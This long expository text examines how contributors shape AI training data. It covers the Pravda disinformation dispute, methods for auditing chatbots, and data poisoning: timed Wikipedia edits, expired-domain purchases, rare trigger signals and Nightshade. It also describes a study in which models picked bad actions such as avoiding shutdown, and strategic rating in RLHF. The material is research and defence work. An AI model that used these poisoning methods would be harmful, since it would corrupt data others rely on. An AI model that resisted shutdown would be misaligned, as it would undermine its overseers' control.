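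Deduplication should work against networks of sites that copy each other, but small edits can get a copied paragraph past it. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared data for a model covering 34 European languages. One of its tools broke each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences and marked the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of them had appeared before. If someone copies a 20-word paragraph and changes only the fifth and tenth words, ten of its 16 sequences change. Only 38 percent still match, so the tool keeps the paragraph. Tilde's English data was too large for this tool, so the company relied on whatever deduplication earlier curators had done.

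Developers also decide how often a model sees each source. Tilde repeated text in small languages up to about 2.4 times. Contributors can't control this, but they can choose which language to write in. Tilde had 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian before repetition and 397 billion of English, so a million planted tokens would make up about forty times as large a share of the Latvian text as of the English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur.

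Finally, a page has to be online before the developer stops collecting text. This cut-off date matters a lot in the best-known dispute about training data.

### The dispute over Pravda

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people.

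The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote mainly about the data that chatbots retrieve, though people often describe the result as corrupted training data.

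In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard hadn't released its full set of prompts and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, run from Britain and Switzerland, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts, repeating each prompt four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. The researchers concluded that data voids explained the citations better than deliberate "grooming" of the models.

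The two explanations are compatible, because someone can fill a data void on purpose, and Lawfare argues that both are at work. If Pravda links appear only for obscure claims, the network may have had no intended effect, or it may have succeeded where it had no competition. The evidence better supports the conclusion that people asking ordinary questions rarely saw these sites, although 13 prompts on a single day aren't enough to establish even that.

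Later tests show how much the results depend on the questions. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, asked only about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent of those answers, and Claude did so in 28 percent.

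Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. They found that 34.6 percent of answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1 percent of these citations, so an operator who blocked only Pravda would have missed nearly all of them. Most were to overt Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which data voids can't explain. The researchers mainly blame the way the assistants choose sources.

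Little of this bears on training. DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. It couldn't test whether a model had learned them, because the Llama model it used has a training cut-off of December 2023. That model could reproduce an article by the Russian broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But DFRLab couldn't get it to reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a model doesn't necessarily learn what Common Crawl has archived.

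DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but that result concerns rare triggers rather than subjects as widely discussed as the war in Ukraine. It is still unknown whether Pravda has changed any model's weights.

### Telling the routes apart

An auditor should start by turning web search off. If a false claim disappears from the answers, it came from retrieved pages. If it remains, the model may have learned it, or may just tend to agree with whatever a question implies.

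Comparing models with different cut-offs helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose a network published 50 false claims in 2025. The auditor invents 50 similar claims that nobody has published, then puts all 100 to one model trained before 2025 and one trained after it, with search off. These are imaginary results:

| Agreement with | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Published claims | 6% | 15% |
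| Invented claims | 5% | 11% |

Agreement with the published claims rose by 9 points, but the newer model is also 6 points more likely to agree with claims in general. Only the remaining 3 points suggest that it learned the published claims in training.

The auditor should then turn search back on and compare well-covered subjects with sparsely covered ones. If bad sources appear only for the sparsely covered subjects, that suggests data voids. If they appear for both, as in Latvia, the way the system chooses sources needs fixing.

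Removing suspect sites from the search results is another useful check. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers that used them fell from 30 of 34 to 1. But the number agreeing with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is small, but possible explanations are that other sites carried the same claims or that what the question implied led the model to agree.

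Comparing a model's answers in different languages can provide evidence about its training data even when outsiders can't inspect that data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. Ordinary Chinese writing may also be more favourable to China than English writing, so this comparison can't show that state media caused the difference.

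Waight and colleagues therefore looked for the state's own wording. They matched 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, to news that the state had scripted or curated. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Commercial models could also complete 3 to almost 10 percent of distinctive 20-word phrases from this news when given the first ten words. These completions are good evidence that the models had trained on the text, but not that the text changed the opinions in their answers.

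### How added text changes a model

To test the effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on news scripted by the government, another on unscripted state-controlled news covering the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary web text. All three then received the same English-language training as assistants. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects, so the scripted wording itself seems to matter. But Llama 2's earlier training had included little Chinese, so there was unusually little existing Chinese text to offset the new articles.

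Text about AI can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, roughly 1 percent of the training data was synthetic text showing AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any training as assistants.

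| Training text | Scenarios the added text covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the good examples survived later training. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the ordinary model. The harm from bad examples spread throughout initial training did not survive, and the model trained on them ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. But bad examples added only near the end of initial training could do lasting harm.

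Developers may not need to train from scratch to get this benefit. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1 percent of initial training gave a rate of 15.2 percent after assistant training, close to the 13.2 percent from adding them throughout. However, average scores on general ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points.

These effects are large, but the test was simple. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, which the models were too small to attempt. The later training also left out methods that leading developers now use, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

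The effect of model size is also unclear. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of early training grows with model size. However, in Graf and colleagues' experiments with brand preferences, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the planted effect after learning to follow instructions, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

### Writing for future models

Some people now write text meant for training future models. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI in some of their experiments, and they thank a group called Hyperstition for curating them. If examples of good behaviour make models safer, writing them could be a public service.

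An individual author shouldn't expect much influence, though. The 1 percent in the main experiment came to about 7.5 million documents. Tilde's model trained on 2 trillion tokens, so 1 percent would be 20 billion. A single writer has a better chance of affecting what models learn about a neglected subject. Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies' vaccine schedules influence models' answers, particularly in languages spoken mostly in one country. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search companies work with reputable news organisations to fill data voids before others do.

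The main objection is that readers can't see who wrote the text behind a model's answer. Waight and colleagues call this laundering, because a government's message then looks like neutral information. If writing for models becomes normal, governments and large companies can also produce far more of it than anyone else. Good intentions don't solve this, since people disagree about which values a model should have.

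Authors can avoid much of the problem by giving labelled collections directly to developers, as Hyperstition did with its stories. Developers can then test the text, decide how much to use and tell the public about it. Spreading the same stories across anonymous websites would take that choice away from them.

A related worry is that writing about dangerous AI will make AI dangerous. The experiments partly support this, because bad examples had a lasting effect when they appeared late in a model's initial training. But developers decide what a model is trained on and when. They can filter out such writing or add good examples, so critics don't have to keep quiet.

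### Defences and what they miss

Most defences check for problems with a text or its source, so they may detect nothing when a company pays for accurate, well-written articles.

| Defence | What it can catch | Evidence on fluent or paid text |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Copies | Made no difference to Graf and colleagues' simulated comments |
| Quality filters | Clumsy or messy pages | Restyling got 5 to 7 percent of documents past them |
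| Rewriting all text with a model | Gibberish and hidden triggers | About two-thirds of planted claims survived, as Graf and colleagues found |
| Site blocklists | Known bad sources | Missed most documents supporting propaganda in one test of search results |
| Limits per source | One site publishing too much | Untested in these studies |
| Provenance records | Text with a risky or undisclosed origin | Proposed by Graf and colleagues, not tested |
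| Unpredictable snapshots | Brief, well-timed edits | Don't apply to pages that stay online |
| Influence estimates | Text that strongly affects an answer | Future work for Tice and colleagues |

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) proposes making Wikipedia snapshots unpredictable. Wikipedia editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the site's official snapshots visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore change an article just before its turn, and the false version would stay in the snapshot after editors had corrected the page. If the snapshot visited articles in random order over 24 hours, an edit that lasted five minutes would have about a 0.35 percent chance of being included. Carlini and colleagues also suggest holding back new edits for a while and leaving out any that trusted moderators reverse.

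"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes a different weakness in datasets that list web addresses instead of storing content. By buying expired domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each file so that users can detect changes. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted this. Checking hashes has the drawback of rejecting files with harmless changes, such as a resized image, and it can't detect an advertisement that was there from the start.

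Blocklists fail because text from interested parties spreads beyond its original publisher. Only 12 percent of the state-linked documents that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a blocklist on search results and found that mainstream sites also carried material supporting Russian propaganda. Having a language model read the documents worked better, but the best model scored only 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Smaller models often mistook discussing a claim for endorsing it, which could lead a developer to delete articles that debunk the claim.

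Broader filters remove more of the honest writing. After blocking known propaganda sites, Tilde sorted its Russian text into 200 topics and dropped those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents, presumably including independent journalism and Russian speakers' accounts of their own lives. Bergmanis and colleagues don't report how much propaganda the topic filter removed.

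A publisher can easily get around a limit on pages per website by opening more websites. If a developer accepted at most 1,000 pages from each site, Pravda's 150 sites could still supply 150,000. The limit has to apply to whoever is behind the sites, so provenance records are the most useful starting point. For each page, a developer could record the owner, any disclosed sponsor, the collection date and whether the text was a comment. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier.

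Influence estimates could show which documents matter enough to investigate, but not who paid for them. An honest review and an equally accurate advertisement might affect an answer by the same amount.

Accurate paid text does harm mostly through its volume. Suppose a dataset has 60 pages about a supplement, and the seller paid for 40 of them. Counting each paid page as one-eighth of a page would cut the seller's share from 67 to 20 percent while keeping the facts available. The developer can do this only if it knows that the same company paid for all 40.

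## When contributors coordinate or withdraw

A company that pays for forty pages can influence a model by itself, while a freelancer with one résumé or a photographer with a few pictures has almost no influence alone. But many such people can agree to change their data in the same way or stop supplying it. Researchers call such coordinated changes algorithmic collective action.

### Planting an association

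In strategic classification, the firm plans for how people will respond. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, reverse this, so that a group of contributors plans for how the firm will train. The group picks a signal, such as an unusual dash in a résumé, and a label it wants the model to attach to the signal, such as "database administrator". Every member adds the dash and claims the label. If the firm's model fits its data as well as possible, the chance that it gives the label to a random résumé with the dash added is at least

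1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ × Δ

- α is the group's share of the data.
- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal.
- Δ is the most by which ordinary data with the signal favours another label over the chosen one, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 résumés and the group controls 1,000 of them, so α is 0.01. One in 10,000 ordinary résumés contains the dash, so ξ is 0.0001. In the worst case, where Δ is 1, the bound is 1 − 99 × 0.0001, or just over 99 percent. Only about 10 ordinary résumés contain the dash, against 1,000 from the group, so a model that fits the data will link the dash to the outcome the group chose. If the group instead used a word that appears in one in 200 ordinary résumés, the guarantee would fall to about 50 percent.

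If no ordinary résumé contains the dash, ξ is 0 and the guarantee is 100 percent for a group of any size. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 documents can plant a rare trigger, regardless of how much other text there is.

The guarantee is weaker for models that fit their data imperfectly. The original proof for this case had an error, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in August 2024.

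A group can also try to make a model ignore something. For example, video creators who want length to stop affecting how a platform ranks them could label each video as if its length were unknown. This usually takes more people. If knowing the length shifts the probability of a label by one percentage point on average, the paper's bound requires about 17 percent of the data for a 90 percent success rate.

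### Testing it on résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with IT skills, and put a rare dash after every twentieth word in some of the training résumés. When they also changed the labels on those résumés to one they had chosen, the model reliably gave that label to new résumés with the dash, even though the researchers had altered fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés.

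Workers often can't change their labels, so the researchers also tested adding the dash only to résumés that already had the chosen label. They needed to alter about 10 percent of those résumés, or 1 to 5 percent of the whole dataset, to get the model to include the label among its predictions, and it still didn't consistently rank that label first. Longer training made both methods more effective, so a firm can't rely on it as a defense.

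The researchers edited the résumés themselves, so the experiment shows what a group could achieve if everyone followed instructions, but not whether freelancers would organise.

### Estimating the effect in advance

Changing data can be risky for members, so they will want to know beforehand whether it is likely to work. The bound on a group's success depends on facts about everyone's data that the group doesn't have. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how members can pool their own data to estimate these facts and subtract a margin for error.

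The margin depends on the number of members as well as their share of the platform. At 95 percent confidence, the margin for a single estimate is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 members and 0.4 points with 100,000. A group with 10 percent of a large platform can therefore plan better than one with 10 percent of a small platform.

Gauthier and colleagues simulated a site with a million car ratings and a group that wanted certain SUVs rated "Poor". The group calculated that it needed about 10 percent of users, but just under 5 percent was enough. Stopping the model from predicting "Excellent" took only about 3 percent, because the group could push each type of car towards its next most common rating. The method assumes that members resemble other users. People campaigning against SUVs probably own fewer of them, so their estimates could be wrong.

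### Why groups may fail

People may prefer to let others do the work. In Hardt and colleagues' simple model, joining is worthwhile when

success rate × (1 − share of the benefit outsiders get) > cost of joining

Suppose a member gains 1 from complete success and gives up 0.3 by joining. If outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when the success rate exceeds 60 percent. If they get 80 percent, joining is never worthwhile. People can free-ride in this way on a planted dash, since anyone who hears about it can add it to a résumé after the model has been trained.

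Groups can also interfere with each other. In experiments on text classification and recommendations, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100 percent when it acted alone to nearly 25 percent when another group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives groups a way to calculate their chances of success when they know only part of what the others are doing.

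### What photographers did at Unsplash

Withdrawing data is also a strategic way to shape it, and there is evidence from real contributors. In August 2020 the free photo site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature pictures that companies could use to train AI. Unsplash didn't pay the photographers or let them opt out, though they could delete their pictures or accounts.

Unsplash had chosen the pictures with a database query that stopped at 25,000 and returned them in a nearly arbitrary order. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) could therefore compare 8,298 photographers with pictures in the dataset to 3,754 whose pictures qualified but were left out. The included photographers had been uploading about 2.9 pictures a month. Their uploads fell by 1.1 a month, or 38 percent, relative to the comparison group.

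| Included photographers | Relative fall in uploads |
|---|---|
| With one picture in the dataset | 22% |
| With several pictures in the dataset | 45% |
| All, up to August 2022 | 34% |
| All, after August 2022 | 49% |

Capable image generators became widely available around August 2022, so the larger fall after that date fits the idea that photographers saw AI as a threat. Photographers with professional equipment also cut back more. Few people left altogether. By May 2023, about 4 percent of the comparison group's accounts were gone, and the share was less than one percentage point higher for included photographers.

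The main weakness is that the included photographers had been uploading about three times as many pictures as the comparison group, so they would have shown a bigger drop in pictures per month even if everyone had slowed down by the same percentage. A statistical model based on percentage changes gave broadly similar results, but it was sensitive to the heaviest uploaders. Among photographers whose Instagram accounts the researchers could match, uploads fell on Unsplash but not on Instagram, which makes a general loss of interest in photography a less likely explanation.

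New pictures also became about 5 percent more similar to the site's existing ones, mostly because the mix of people uploading had changed. A developer that relies on such a site may therefore get less variety as well as fewer pictures.

The researchers' estimate for the whole site is much less reliable. They calculate that releasing every picture for commercial AI would have cut new pictures by 39 percent, although their introduction says half. Using the same method, they estimate that the actual release cost the site about 19,000 pictures over three years. But 1.1 fewer pictures a month from each of 8,298 photographers is about 9,000 a month, a rate that would reach 19,000 in just over two months.

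### Strikes, blocked crawlers and altered pictures

In a data strike, users organise to stop contributing data or to delete what they have contributed. *Crowding Out The Noise* places strikes within wider research on "data leverage", the use of people's data to put pressure on technology companies.

A data strike generally takes more people than planting a signal does. If a model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, losing a random 10 percent of them raises the error by only about 5 percent. Strikers have the most leverage when their data is hard to replace. If they withdraw 90 percent of the pictures of a rare orchid, the error on that orchid roughly triples by the same rule.

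Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, reported that such restrictions covered at least 5 percent of the text in C4, a popular web dataset, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore the file, and it doesn't affect copies that developers already have.

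Artists can alter their pictures before posting them. Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style. Nightshade, from the same team, is meant to make models learn false associations, such as treating dogs as cats. Its method is poisoning, but its makers say they want to make unlicensed pictures costly enough that developers will pay for licences.

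Neither tool offers dependable protection. In 2024 researchers from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind showed that simple steps such as enlarging a picture could defeat Glaze and similar tools. In 2025 another team published LightShed, which detects and removes Nightshade's changes. Artists are at a lasting disadvantage because they can't strengthen the protection on copies developers have already collected, while developers can wait for better removal tools.

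### When withholding data backfires

A publisher may compete with the AI company that wants its data. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models this as a Stackelberg game. The publisher decides how much of its data to share, then the AI company decides how much to buy from outside experts instead.

In their example, the whole audience is worth 1 to either side and a full set of expert data costs 0.32. If the publisher shares nothing, the AI company buys the full set and takes every user, leaving the publisher with 0. If the publisher shares 68 percent of its data, the AI company no longer gains by buying more, and the publisher keeps 32 percent of the audience. Even after paying the AI company 0.1 per unit to take the data, the publisher is left with about 0.25, so it is better off paying to share than sharing nothing.

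If the price is zero in the same formulas and expert data costs 0.9, the publisher needs to share only 10 percent and keeps 90 percent of the audience. If expert data costs more than 1, the publisher can safely share nothing. As with the rare orchid, withholding works best for people whose data has no cheap substitute.

The model assumes that expert data can fully replace the publisher's data and that the AI company must take whatever the publisher offers. It is more useful for explaining why a boycott might fail than for predicting who will pay whom. In a broader version, where the two sources of data overlap less, the publisher and the AI company can both gain from a deal in which the company pays.

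### Bargaining or manipulation

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". Platforms use workers' data to rank and manage them, and a worker acting alone cannot negotiate. Coordination gives workers some influence, much as a union does, and needn't do much harm to others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which adding one song to a sample of playlists made a music recommender suggest the song more often, while other users' recommendations stayed largely the same.

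Photographers are already bargaining in more familiar ways. In Connected Archives' *An Open Letter to Cosmopolitan Germany on AI Training Rights* (2026), a group representing photographers objects to contracts that make open-ended AI use a condition of work.

The case against coordination is that it may harm people outside the group. A client who searches for a database administrator could end up hiring someone because their résumé contained a particular dash, and honest applicants without the dash would lose work. Car buyers would see worse ratings for SUVs because a group dislikes SUVs. Drivers could use the same methods to raise fares, which might be fair to drivers but would cost passengers more.

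Both arguments have merit, and the facts of a campaign can help an operator decide between them. Withholding one's own pictures deceives nobody. Adding a favourite song to one's own playlist is close to ordinary use, although a record label that paid for the additions would be buying influence. Claiming a skill one doesn't have is a false statement, however many people make it. An operator can reasonably reject false labels while negotiating over the grievance that led to them.

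### What an operator can do

**Filtering** suits planted signals. In the earlier example, about 1,000 of the 1,010 résumés with the dash have the same label, so an operator could search for rare features that almost always occur with one label. Standardising punctuation would remove the dash. The group could switch to an ordinary word, but it would need more members. Gauthier and colleagues cite research in which stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from relying heavily on any one feature, made models harder to poison but slightly less accurate. None of these studies tested filters against a group that adapts to them, and filtering cannot restore data that people have withdrawn.

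**Licensing** gives contributors a reason to stay. In October 2022 Unsplash introduced a paid programme that bars AI training, and photographers with pictures in the AI dataset were three times as likely to join as the comparison group. Those photographers were also more active to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. Photographers may be less willing to license their work for AI training. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that 89.9 percent of responding members of a photographers' association weren't interested in doing so.

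**Payment** is worth considering when replacing lost data would cost more. Suppose 1,000 contributors each upload three pictures a month and would cut back by 38 percent without payment. The operator would lose 1,140 pictures a month. If each costs $2 to replace, the operator could pay each contributor up to about $2.28 a month before replacement became cheaper, provided that payment prevented the whole drop. Nobody has tested whether it would at Unsplash. People with several pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly, which suggests paying them more. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, a 2025 revision by Peukert and colleagues, proposes compensation that changes over time.

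**Consultation** has the least evidence behind it. In the photographers' survey, 85.3 percent wanted AI training to require permission by default. Unsplash didn't ask permission, so its experience can't show whether asking would have kept people uploading. Asking may also change the data. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) warn in *Opting In?* that people who agree to AI training may differ from those who refuse, and that telling people about the training may change how they behave.

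An operator could test its options on a small scale before releasing a whole collection. It could ask one random group of contributors for permission, offer a second group payment as well as asking permission, and leave a third group's work out of the release. Comparing the groups' uploads over the following year would show how much data the operator would lose under each option. The operator should also compare the kinds of work people upload, because the total could hold steady even if the most distinctive contributors left.

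## Collecting human feedback from raters with a stake

Raters can influence a model more easily than a photographer can. A photographer has to change or withhold real work, whereas developers ask raters only for opinions, and a false opinion takes no more effort than an honest one. Developers use these opinions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a trained model towards answers people prefer.

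### From votes to scores

In RLHF, raters typically see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model that gives each answer a score, then adjusts the main model to produce high-scoring answers. The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise preferences into one score for each competitor. If answers A and B have scores a and b, then

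chance that a rater prefers A = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' votes as likely as possible. Suppose 75 percent of raters prefer A to B. Scores of 1.1 for A and 0 for B fit this result, because e^1.1 is about 3, and 3 ÷ (3 + 1) is 75 percent. If two-thirds of raters prefer B to C, then C scores about −0.7. The formula then predicts that 86 percent would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them.

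The formula treats all raters as sharing the same scores and differing only by chance. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what happens when raters really disagree. In its example, users of a college admissions chatbot vote on whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users come from richer families and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20 percent gain 10. The information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user on average. But 80 percent of the votes go against it, so the formula scores it 1.4 lower than the alternative and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

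### Why raters exaggerate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited votes and every pair of answers equally likely to come up, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Voters under this rule have a well-known incentive to misreport their preferences by ranking a strong rival to their favorite below options they know are worse.

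Suppose three raters each compare every pair of four answers. Two prefer A, then B, then C, then D. The third prefers B, then A, then C, then D, but pretends that A is the worst.

| Answer | Comparisons won if all are honest | Comparisons won if the third rater lies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| B | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| C | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| D | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The lie makes B the winner. The third rater voted honestly between A and B and lied only when comparing A with C and D, so an operator who checked only the votes between the two leading answers would find nothing wrong.

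### Averages and medians

Raters can also exaggerate when they give numbers. Suppose three raters are asked how cautious a chatbot should be on a ten-point scale, and they want 2, 5 and 6. The mean is 4.33. If the third rater reports 10, the mean rises to 5.67, much closer to the 6 that rater wants. The median stays at 5. The third rater could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from 6.

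Taking the median of raters' reports is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by lying, when the raters are choosing a single number and have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when each rater has one ideal value and likes the result less the further it moves from that value in either direction. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, note that in this case even a group of raters can't all gain by lying together. But this protection assumes one report per person, and someone who controls two of three accounts can choose the median.

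The median can also be less accurate. If raters are honestly estimating the same quantity and their errors follow a bell curve, a median needs about 57 percent more raters than a mean to be equally precise. The median also can't give more weight to the best rater. If one rater always gives the right answer and two others are always too low, the median is too low every time.

### When answers have several qualities

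*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic rater can badly distort existing methods. In a case like the one used in the proof, rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both, while style B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The raters' combined score is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developer picks A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as rater 2 likes it, their preferences on warmth cancel out and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

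Taking the median for each quality separately doesn't always help. Suppose three raters give the two qualities these weights:

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rater 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.15, so A wins. Rater 1 slightly prefers B (0.75 to 0.70) and can make B win by claiming not to care about warmth. That lowers the median weight on warmth to 0, and B wins 0.15 to 0.10. If the developer could adjust detail and warmth independently, rater 1 would want plenty of both and would have no reason to lie.

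Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that the developer can choose any combination of qualities. Their method estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own votes, allows for uncertainty in the estimates, and takes the median weight for each quality across raters. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per rater, so quadrupling the votes halves it.

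The method needs a lot of data. One part of its error bound grows in proportion to the number of raters, so keeping that part constant with twice as many raters takes four times as many votes from each, or eight times as many in total. This applies even if all the raters agree. Real qualities are also often linked. For example, more detail usually makes an answer longer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without the assumption that qualities are independent, any fully strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, such a method would achieve a tenth of the possible benefit in the worst case.

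### Counting only the direction of a vote

Another approach is to ignore how strongly raters feel. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that settling each choice between two answers by a separate vote is strategyproof. A "random dictatorship", which follows one randomly chosen rater on each question, is also strategyproof. The rater is chosen at random, so if 60 percent of raters prefer A, the model gives A 60 percent of the time. A developer can build this behaviour into a single model.

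Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof if raters always vote consistently and the training questions match those the model will later face. This is compatible with Siththaranjan and colleagues' Borda result because the two papers make different assumptions about the finished model. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the developer looks for the highest-scoring answer, which gives raters a reason to push a rival answer out of first place. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model gives each answer about as often as raters chose it, which removes that reason. Developers who train hard for high scores shouldn't rely on the strategyproofness result.

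Ignoring how strongly people feel can make outcomes worse. In the Pell Grant example, a random dictatorship would mention the grants only 20 percent of the time, although always mentioning them would do the most good. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case. The loss was limited in the four sets of real preferences they studied, which covered kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But on the chatbot answers, some people did worse than if the model had chosen at random.

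Developers could also use payments to encourage honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including peer prediction and versions of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which charges participants for the harm their reports cause everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### When the truth comes out later

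When ratings concern facts that the operator can eventually check, such as whether a road was congested, the operator can give accurate raters more influence. But some scoring rules reward raters for misreporting what they believe. Hao and Duan give the example of a platform that assigns a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. A rater who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of congestion can expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting 0.6, but 0.6 for reporting 0.8.

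Their own rule reduces each rater's weight in proportion to the squared error:

new weight = old weight × (1 − step size × average squared error)

A rater whose true estimate is 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24 when reporting 0.6 and 0.28 when reporting 0.8, so honesty gives the lower error. Hao and Duan also prove that the platform's average error approaches that of the best single rater, but the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 50 raters, the platform's average squared error could still exceed the best rater's by as much as 0.42 after 100 rounds, whereas always answering "50 percent" gives a total error of only 0.25. The limit on the excess falls to 0.04 after 10,000 rounds, but that would take almost 200 years with weekly updates, one of the schedules they mention. In their experiments, the platform found the best rater much sooner than the guarantee requires.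 The rule can't help with questions of taste or politics, where no later fact settles who was right.

### Ordinary users' votes

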